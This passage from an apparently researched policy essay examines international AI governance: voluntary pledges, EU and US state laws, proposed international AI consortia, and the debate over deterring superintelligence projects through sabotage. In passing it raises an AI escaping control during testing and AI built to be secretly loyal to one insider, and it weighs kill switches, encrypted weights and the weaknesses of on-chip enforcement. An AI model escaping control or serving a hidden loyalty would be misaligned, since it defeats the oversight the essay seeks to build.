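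The Paris call is more international. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models, with the non-sensitive results in a public repository. They also promised better warnings of serious incidents, including loss of control over an AI system, and will study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Britain, Japan and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but the British, Japanese and US governments are not on the Canadian prime minister's office's list of signatories, as given in Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

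Of the ten companies, only Cohere and Mistral have a home government that signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have made promises to foreign governments, which do not regulate them at home. Libnanews (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up.

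A voluntary promise can become legally enforceable. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose promise deceives consumers about its practices. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer under investigation can offer to reduce a serious risk, and the European Commission can then make the offer binding. In both cases the sanction comes from existing law, so a promise matters most where a regulator already has authority over the company.

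### When competitors agree to slow down

Developers could also agree with one another to limit themselves. The second step of Amodei's plan for slower AI development depends on such coordination. But competition law is meant to prevent rivals from agreeing to delay products or restrict research.

Good intentions are not a sufficient defense under competition law. American engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because competition law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. An AI safety agreement would have a better purpose, but both cases show that authorities can object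 to restraints on quality and technical development as well as to price-fixing.

The risk depends on what the companies agree to do. If they share a test for biological dangers, each can still decide when to release its model, but a common release date or a joint limit on training would take away that freedom. The companies that signed the White House Accord plan to meet regularly to set standards, and they would face less risk if they kept to testing methods and published the results.

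Companies can ask a competition authority for its view before they act, and EU law allows some restrictive agreements if their benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers. A legislature could grant an exemption, or a government could impose the limit itself, so that each company would be obeying a law rather than a deal with its rivals. But a US exemption would not bind competition authorities in the EU or China, and it would not stop a company outside the agreement from taking customers from the companies in it.

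### What developers must do in late 2026

The strongest laws specific to frontier AI come from the EU and individual American states.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties began in August 2025; the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026 | Document models; for the most powerful, also assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
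| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois also has a frontier AI law. Courts could strike down the state laws, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

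For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. A $1 million fine under California's law would equal about ten minutes of revenue, so that law is more useful for obtaining information than for deterring a company that expects to gain from a violation. The EU can also restrict a model or order it withdrawn from the market, which may matter more to a developer than the fine.

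Developers that placed models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply with EU rules. The EU's powers are also very new, and a regulator with a legal power does not necessarily have the staff or political support to use it against a large American company.

### One model in three jurisdictions

Suppose a developer based in California rents a data center in a country with no frontier AI law. It trains a model there, uses it internally for several months and then sells it in the EU. The United States requires a license to send advanced chips to that country.

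| Stage | Who can inspect | Who can halt it | Who can fine the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting the chips | US Commerce Department, through the license application | Commerce Department, by refusing the license | Commerce Department, for breaking export rules |
| Training the model | The host government, if it has or creates the power | The host government, under its general powers | California, if the developer breaks its own safety framework |
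| Using the model internally | Nobody on site under these AI laws; California receives summaries of risk assessments | Nobody under these AI laws | California, as above |
| Selling the model in the EU | The EU's AI Office, through documents and tests of the model | The European Commission, by restricting or withdrawing the model | The European Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

The widest gap is in the two middle stages. The EU's powers depend largely on the developer bringing the model to the EU market, and the AI Act exempts research and development before that point. European officials can later ask how the developer trained the model, but they cannot inspect a data center abroad without the host country's consent. The power to withdraw a model from the European market comes too late if the model escapes during a test before its release.

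The Commerce Department has more influence when it grants the chip license, which it could make conditional on security measures or regular reports. But as Ansari points out, export controls do not themselves provide a way to check how anyone uses the chips once they are abroad. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine methods that the United States could introduce in about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what purpose. They suggest that these methods might also help monitor international agreements.

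Washington could also control the finished model. The June order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models worked as an export license requirement, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls. A similar order could keep the new model out of the EU. But export law controls who may receive a technology, so the order would not by itself stop the developer from using an unsafe model for its own work.

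Certifying countries would close some of this gap. If the EU refused models trained in uncertified countries, the host government would have to regulate the data center or lose the developer's business. The EU's control over its market would then affect training as well. This pressure would disappear if the developer decided the EU market was not worth the trouble.

### Does the Governance Organization already solve this?

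The four models may seem to have no gap here, because the Governance Organization's standards and audits would apply to developers. Ho and colleagues add that the organization might monitor compliance independently or with industry groups. One could also read jurisdictional certification as a detailed version of the Governance Organization rather than an alternative to it, since the two proposals share several authors.

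This objection is right about the organization's purpose. A Governance Organization that certified countries and had the support of most countries with large markets would cover much of civilian AI. However, the objection leaves out the organization's dependence on states for enforcement. The organization could write a standard and find that a developer had violated it, but only a state could revoke the developer's license, seize its chips or close its market. If the developer's home state valued a lead in AI more than the standard, the finding would have little effect.

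An international body can bind companies directly if it controls something they need. The International Seabed Authority can penalize a mining company or suspend its contract because members have given it control over deep-seabed mining rights. AI has no comparable shared resource, but states could create one by using the Governance Organization's input controls to ration access to advanced chips. The countries that design and make those chips would first have to give up one of their strongest means of influence. A single powerful state can also offer companies a way around such a body, as The Metals Company's application to Washington shows.

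## Would a single international developer end the race?

States race to build advanced AI because more than one of them can build it, and they struggle to control it because private companies do most of the building. A monopoly consortium, a multinational body with the sole right to build the most advanced AI, would address both problems. Regulators would have only one developer to watch. No company could move its frontier work to a country with laxer rules, provided that every country able to host such work upheld the consortium's monopoly.

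### One builder and a ban on everyone else

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single international developer established by treaty. They argue that testing finished models comes too late, because a system may gain dangerous abilities during training. They think someone must watch the training and be able to stop it, and that this requires a single facility and a moratorium on advanced AI everywhere else.

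The moratorium would apply to training runs above a compute threshold. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation. Member governments would order cloud companies to block larger training runs, keep a directory of advanced chips, and refuse chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The consortium would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved. Specialized systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue as before.

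Inside the facility, researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs whose behavior they could predict and limit. They would build something stronger only after proving the current model safe. If they couldn't, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The most sensitive computers would have no internet connection, staff would work in separate compartments, and contracts would bar them from similar work after they left. The site might be in a neutral country such as Singapore. Any country could join the moratorium and share the benefits, though far fewer people would see the research itself. The first benefits would be scientific results, such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to pass on.

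A single laboratory would probably explore fewer approaches to safety than many would. Hausenloy and colleagues accept this and consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead, though it would be harder to secure. The laboratory's methods could also leak. If its researchers found a way to get the same capability from a smaller model, someone outside could apply it to a large one. The paper cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as a precedent for keeping secrets, but the project did not keep its secrets from the Soviet Union. Hatz reports that Ord, who studied Soviet spying, concluded that even an AI project with wartime security would leak its key ideas fast enough for rivals to stay close behind.

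The ban would therefore have to hold even against people who knew the consortium's methods. Hausenloy and colleagues think governments would need no new monitoring at home, because cloud companies already track the size of training runs. But Ansari points out that these records leave out a developer's own data centers and don't combine work spread across several providers. A ban on training would also leave existing models in circulation. Meta has published the weights of its largest Llama 3 model, which by Belfield's figures took 40 times as much computation to train as MAGIC would allow.

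### What exclusivity changes

The Frontier AI Collaborative might also build advanced AI, but everyone else could keep building it. The same is true of a "CERN for AI" that only pools money and computers. CERN has no legal monopoly on particle physics, and its largest accelerator is unmatched because nobody else has paid to build one as large.

In the earlier example from the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster. An international laboratory that joins them as a third competitor raises the risk to 67%, while one that replaces them lowers it to zero, because it has nobody to beat and so no reason to cut corners. A real monopolist could still have an accident. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, adds that teams inside one project may race each other.

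### Consortia of allies

Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable, partly because of the risk of theft. He proposes an international agency, a chip agreement, and a partnership in which the US government, its democratic allies and leading companies would build frontier AI together. His model is the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share the costs and get access in tiers behind the United States. The partnership would start with a pilot project and commit more money with each generation of chips. Companies could still compete with it, but chipmakers would sell their newest products to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, so companies would have to join or use older chips.

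Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes a model based on Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. It presents Intelsat as an alternative to CERN and the Manhattan Project because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", while acknowledging that many of the details are surely wrong.

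| | MAGIC | Belfield's partnership | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all countries; the United States and China could lead it | The United States, democratic allies and companies | The United States and eight allies as founders; others can buy in |
| How it stops other developers | A ban on training above 10²⁴ operations | First claim on the newest chips | Members need approval to train above 10²⁷ operations; outsiders that do so lose AI-related trade |
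| Who decides | No voting rules yet | The US government, after consulting the others | The United States on most questions, a larger majority on major ones |
| Place for China | Member | None | Possible member, but not a founder |

Intelsat for AGI would allow far larger outside projects than MAGIC, as long as they did not produce AI that could automate much of AI research. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that restricting only the most dangerous capabilities would let others build useful AI, such as forecasting tools, which might weaken both the incentive to race and companies' opposition. However, developers may not be able to separate the dangerous capabilities from the useful ones in practice.

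### The countries left outside

An allied consortium ends the race only among its members. Its supporters hope it would also calm the wider race, because a larger lead gives the leader time to be careful. In the race model, when everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. Merging Western projects could increase the lead, but China's response could change both the lead and the enmity.

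| Situation (invented figures) | Lead | Enmity | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% |
| The merger doubles the lead and China does not react | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Each side now considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster | 0.4 | 1 | 60% |
| China also speeds up and restores the old gap | 0.2 | 1 | 80% |

The 2024 note from Forethought suggests that China might react by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A US government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to slow down at the critical moment. The note describes the overall effect as unclear, with a best guess that the race between the two countries would intensify.

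Belfield is more optimistic, at least when the alternative is a purely American project. Washington would have trouble preparing a surprise attack if it first had to persuade allies and companies. The partnership would also produce risk assessments for its members and could share redacted versions with China. These are real advantages over a national project, but a partnership that excluded China and bought up the best chips would probably look more threatening to Beijing than several competing companies would. Belfield himself expects adversaries to object to it as they do to export controls.

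Intelsat for AGI offers China more. If China stayed out but stopped training frontier models, it would get access to some of the project's AI, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a small share of the equity. The draft divides 5% of the equity equally among countries in good standing and another 5% by population. If every country qualified, China, with about 17% of the world's people, would get roughly 0.9%, compared with 52% for the United States. A much stronger consortium could also later break the promise about sovereignty.

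### What the United States offered in 1946

A universal consortium would leave no rival outside, but to form one, rivals would have to agree on who gives up what first. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on this for nuclear technology.

In March 1946 a report by Dean Acheson, David Lilienthal and their advisers, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. They doubted that inspectors alone could police national programs, because much of the work needed to build a bomb was also needed for nuclear power. If the authority alone were allowed to do this work, any government that attempted it would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed. The proposal for MAGIC relies on the same reasoning.

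Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and would work out the controls afterward.

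Each sequence left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own program while the United States still had the bomb. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have destroyed its weapons before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Under either plan, the Americans would still have known how to build another bomb. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

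According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame rising Cold War tensions, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Yet they find that the shock of the bomb made leaders seriously consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive. Forethought's reason for drafting a treaty now is similar, in that political opinion might change suddenly and leave little time to write one.

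The AI proposals differ on the same sequence. Hausenloy and colleagues, who set aside political feasibility, imagine the United States and a few other countries banning advanced AI at home first, with a treaty and the consortium to follow. The leaders would then give up their advantage early, roughly as Gromyko demanded. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the fifth and final phase, when the allies' lead might be at its largest. This is closer to Baruch's order, and it would give China a reason to refuse similar to the Soviet Union's.

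### Who holds the models?

If all members of a consortium kept to the ban, they would stop competing with each other to develop AI. But if the consortium built a decisive AI system, one member might be able to seize it. The members would face the commitment problem among themselves, because each would have to trust whoever controlled the data centers and the models inside them.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how, if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, because its board would decide whose instructions the AI followed. The note presents this as one possibility among several. Competitors might instead catch up quickly, or the technology might take years to have much effect.

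Intelsat for AGI has the most detailed safeguards of the three designs. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the nine founders, so any four of the other eight could block them. But companies could buy up to 23% of the equity in non-voting shares. If they bought the full 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 shares, or 67.5%, and could reach two-thirds by itself. The founders' consent would then be the only formal check, and the draft treaty omits that requirement. Enforcement is also a major decision, so the other members could not vote to act against the United States unless it agreed.

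The physical safeguards may therefore matter more than the votes. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and the founders could decrypt the model only if six of the nine agreed. These measures would make a stored model harder to steal, but they would protect a running model less well, because chips ordinarily need the decrypted weights and the host government could seize the building and disconnect the switches. Special hardware might prevent this, but Ansari ranks enforcement features built into chips among the least mature controls.

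Allies could also withhold chipmaking supplies that the United States needed. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and South Korea and Japan are essential to the supply chain. Belfield suggests that allies shut out of an American project might start their own, though he doubts that East Asian allies would risk losing American military protection. The allies' influence would be greatest while the American project still needed new chips and would shrink if AI helped the United States make its own.

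Forethought would make the first agreement temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Intelsat also began with temporary rules, which gave the United States about 61% of the votes in 1964. The permanent agreement of 1971 capped any member at 40%. But the United States still needed its partners when it gave up control, because an American satellite could not carry a call to France without a ground station in or near France. Members of an AGI project would settle the permanent terms after AGI had shifted the balance of power, when the strongest members might no longer need the others.

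The table applies the earlier test to a consortium that includes all the leading AI states and to one that includes only the United States and its allies.

| Problem | Universal consortium | Allied consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Promises undone by power shifts | Partly. No state would own the lead at first, but a member might seize it. | Partly. Allies would have some hold over the leader, while outsiders would have only its promises. |
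| Racing among leading states | Yes, if the ban holds. | Partly. Members would stop racing one another, but the race with outsiders could intensify. |
| Coordination in an emergency | Partly. One operator could shut down its own systems, but not older or smaller models elsewhere. | Partly. The same applies, and outsiders might not trust the operator's warnings. |
| Control of private developers | Partly. Frontier companies would become contractors or stop, but each state would have to police its own territory. | Partly. Companies in countries outside the alliance could continue. |

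A universal consortium earns the only full "yes", and it is also the design that governments are least likely to accept.

### Is one developer too powerful?

The 2024 note from Forethought concludes, with great uncertainty, that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of the power it would concentrate. There would be no competitor with the expertise to expose its abuses. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would work so closely with the US government that neither could easily check the other. Someone inside could also more easily build AI that was secretly loyal to them. A government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but it could also withdraw that permission, whereas a company with competitors has to serve its customers to survive.

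Defenders of a consortium reply that the present system is hardly democratic. *Taking control* (2023) argues that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of a technology that corporations now develop in a race. That claim depends on voting rules that nobody has written. Belfield notes that only four or five of the largest technology companies and their partners could still afford frontier training in 2024, so power was already concentrated. He also expects a project with several governments to face more public debate than a secret national one. Forethought's work on world government also favors several governments over one, because the others could resist if one of them became authoritarian.

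This reply is persuasive if the alternative is a single national project, because a consortium would then add checks. It is weaker if the alternative is several well-regulated companies. Belfield describes the change as going from perhaps four frontier projects to perhaps one. If one of four developers abuses its AI, the other three have comparable systems with which to detect and resist the abuse, but if there is only one developer, nobody else has such a system.

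## Can the threat of sabotage take the place of an agreement?

A consortium or a treaty works only if rivals agree to join it. Deterrence might restrain them without an agreement, if each state expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain a decisive lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

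The argument starts from what other states would fear if one state tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. That state could dominate the others if it kept control of the system, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way, and a government that understands this has little reason to start.

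Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and moves up to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical strikes on data centers or their power plants. The top rungs are attacks on many data centers at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

They also propose several measures to keep the standoff stable. Governments would explain the ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They would build large data centers far from cities and let rivals inspect them, to show which ones serve only ordinary customers. They would keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small rogue states, which the threat might not deter, and agree not to fortify their AI projects. Burying a large data center could take three to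 five times as long as building a normal one, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and they also want governments to preserve it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the two claims. Oscar Delaney, who works at IAPS, divides the prediction into three steps, with the United States in the lead and China threatening sabotage:

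- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70% likely).
- If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (about 60%).
- If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. As Delaney defines the second step, China has already carried out attacks even in the favorable case, so deterrence in the strict sense would have failed because the threat alone was not enough.

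History gives some reason to doubt the prediction. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear program in the 1940s. It considered crippling China's program in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, but did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat through AI. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition.

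Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that attitudes will change as security officials grasp what is at stake, and that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They point out that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low. This makes the lower rungs of the escalation ladder plausible, but it is weaker evidence that a government would bomb a nuclear power's data centers.

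According to Delaney, whether governments should want MAIM depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how one values a future that the United States and China share. Someone who thinks safety requires a long delay might accept some risk of war to get that delay.

### Where is the red line?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for deterrence. The first three concern the red line, the point at which a state will act. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, others must be able to monitor the line, and both sides must understand where it is. The threatening state must also have the means and the will to act. The rival's expected loss must exceed what it hopes to gain, and the prospect of loss must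 influence its decisions.

Nuclear deterrence largely meets the conditions on red lines, because a missile attack is a distinct event that radar and satellites can detect. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest "intelligence recursion" as a red line for AI, the point at which AI can keep improving itself without human researchers. The critics object that developers will approach this point gradually. AI might do 30% of the research one year and 50% the next, and no single step would seem to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that a model built for ordinary programming may also be good at AI research, and that developers can improve it after training in ways they did not foresee.

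Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to find out. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian pilots near NATO territory, who are more cautious because they cannot be sure what would get them shot down.

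These examples show that a vague line can deter, but in both cases the defender can wait until something visible has happened. A government can see that its power grid has failed and then decide how to respond. Under MAIM, however, it has to act before its rival succeeds, based on a judgment about what a research project will lead to. The rival may believe that it has not crossed the line, and would then regard the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

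### Would rivals notice in time?

Jason Ross Arnold imagines two possible mistakes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). In one, the United States mistakes a Chinese stockpile of chips for a bid for superintelligence when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. In the other, American spies miss a new model design and react too late.

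Large data centers are the easiest part of an AI project to watch. Improvements in algorithms are much harder to detect, because a better training method can raise a model's capability without a new building or an unusual purchase of chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American developers had spent on comparable models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 surprised them. Underestimating DeepSeek did little strategic harm because R1 did not give China a decisive lead, but the episode showed that counting chips can leave a government with a poor estimate of a rival's progress.

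Algorithmic progress also increases the number of projects to watch. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026) models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls after someone first demonstrates it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. As it falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring. A standoff between two governments with a few dozen large data centers could turn into an attempt to monitor many states and companies, some of which might not respond to threats.

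Distributed training would make detection harder still. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, warn that developers could spread a project over many sites or hide it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development currently needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers that give off a lot of heat. The evidence so far favors Hendrycks and Khoja, since the largest models that start-ups have trained across continents are far smaller than the leading ones. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that, once AI needs less centralized computing, AI inspectors could examine a facility and report only whether it complies. Arnold objects that these inspectors do not exist yet and may not be developed until after the danger has arisen.

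AI-led research shortens the time states have to respond to a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a tenfold speedup, which compresses a decade of AI development into a year. If a rival then needs a month each to detect the speedup, confirm it and decide what to do, the leader gains two and a half years of ordinary progress. Abecassis thinks the process could plausibly be too fast for anyone to identify and respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of recursion and superintelligence. If that proves too optimistic, they propose that states agree on an earlier red line.

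A state that fears domination may attack without good evidence. Suppose domination by a rival would do it 100 points of harm, and an attack has a 60% chance of preventing that. If a missile strike carries an expected harm of 20 points because it might start a war, the strike is worthwhile once the state sees a one-in-three chance that its rival is about to dominate it. If covert sabotage carries an expected harm of only 3 points, a 5% chance is enough, so the state could be wrong 19 times out of 20 and still think its policy sensible. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to have more cyber options so that they can avoid using missiles. Those options would make each attack less destructive, but would also lead states to attack on weaker evidence.

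Better inspections would reduce these errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand such inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot detect, and it needs the inspections to detect them. It would have to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, and governments have good reason to resist such blackmail.

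### Would the threat stop anyone?

A state can deter by denial, which means convincing a rival that its project will fail, or by punishment, which means making the rival regret even a successful project. MAIM relies mainly on denial. Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay, because developers can rebuild from earlier versions of their models. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued at a slower pace. He concedes that this is a small sample, and players in an exercise do not face a real war.

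Michael Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller of RAND wrote one of the first critiques of MAIM. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier AI more fragile than this suggests. They argue that most laboratories have lax security and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

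The RAND critics also question what a state would gain by giving in, since a state that stops its AI program to avoid an attack loses roughly as much as it would from the attack. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. A successful bid for dominance is worth 100 points, a failed one is worth nothing, and a state that holds back keeps ordinary AI worth 10 points. A penalty applies only to a failed bid, because nobody could punish a state that had become dominant.

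| Chance that sabotage stops the bid | Expected value of trying, with no further penalty | Penalty needed to make holding back the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | More than 80 |
| 70% | 30 | More than 29 |
| 85% | 15 | More than 6 |
| 95% | 5 | None |

The threat of sabotage that works 95% of the time deters a state without any added penalty. If sabotage works only 50% of the time, the threatening state would also need a penalty almost as large as the prize for success, which probably means threatening a wider war. Some penalty would be necessary even at 95% if holding back were worth nothing to the threatened state, as when a rival demanded an end to all advanced AI work. The threat is therefore more likely to work if it leaves useful AI projects alone, but then rivals must be able to tell them from dangerous ones.

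Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can help even against a state that refuses to stop. Protecting a project against sabotage would take money and time from research, and a state that rejected both negotiations and inspections would reveal its intentions. They also think that linking the threat to recursion in particular would push developers toward safer methods. These benefits are reasonable, but they amount to slowing a race, which is less than the stable standoff the original paper describes.

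### What happens after an attack?

MAD deters a first strike because enough of the victim's weapons would survive for it to strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a formula. Let *V* be the value of disarming the enemy, *π* the chance that a first strike succeeds, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of the attack itself. Striking first is worthwhile only if

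*V* > [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*.

With *I* = 10 and *D* = 1,000, the prize must exceed about 122 to justify a strike with a 90% chance of success, but 9,100 to justify one with a 10% chance. Submarines and mobile missiles keep the chance of success low, so each side can risk waiting.

The same paper argues that an AI race has no equivalent of this second strike, because the first state to build AI that it controls would dominate its rivals in every domain. A state that planned to act would therefore have to do so before its rival finished. Mazarr argues that MAIM therefore reverses the logic of MAD, since it relies on a constant threat to strike first, whereas MAD made first strikes pointless. He and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

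Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but argue that it does not matter, because MAIM relies on preemption and so does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack. They compare it to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both have them. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war.

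Nuclear weapons weaken the case for MAIM in another way. If Fearon is right that AI will not overcome nuclear arsenals, a rival's superintelligence is less threatening and states have less reason to attack it. If he is wrong, a state that waits too long may lose its ability to respond. A country with a more secure arsenal has less need for MAIM, and sabotaging its AI projects is more dangerous for other states.

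The risk of escalation may also grow over time. According to *Against racing to AGI*, AI projects could become so resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage that only missile strikes would still threaten them. A government would then have no milder option.

Several critics would instead use deterrence or defense to protect AI projects. Hatz describes a suggestion by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller propose a resilience strategy intended neither to win the race nor to slow it. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while each disperses and hardens its own systems. He is confident in this approach because he expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, so that no country suddenly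 gains an absolute advantage. If recursive self-improvement produces a sudden jump, the two countries' promises would face the same commitment problem as any other promises of restraint.

| Question | MAIM | Mazarr's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| May a state attack a rival's AI project? | Yes, if the project seeks dominance | No, and both sides promise not to |
| Should data centers be easy to attack? | Yes, though far from cities | No |
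| What makes a state feel safe? | It can stop a rival's project | It can survive an attack and respond |

A government cannot easily follow both plans, because Mazarr considers hardened data centers stabilizing, while Hendrycks and colleagues would see them as preparation for a bid for dominance.

Both sides cite the Cold War as support. Hendrycks and colleagues compare their rule against fortifying data centers to the ABM Treaty. But that treaty protected each country's ability to retaliate, and it did not encourage either one to attack the other's weapons programs. A closer equivalent in AI would protect each country's ability to recover.

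### The institutions that deterrence would need

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the simplest forms of MAIM require no new treaties, but that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. These forms would need at least three arrangements between rivals.

The first is a process for setting and changing thresholds. The Commission on Frontier AI could advise on these thresholds, as it could on those for mutual restraint, but only the governments could say what would lead them to attack.

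Rivals would also need to see into each other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not preparing an attack. The Governance Organization could inspect data centers, but its inspectors might also identify targets. To allow inspections, a government would have to believe that passing one would lower the risk of an attack by more than the information inspectors gathered would raise it.

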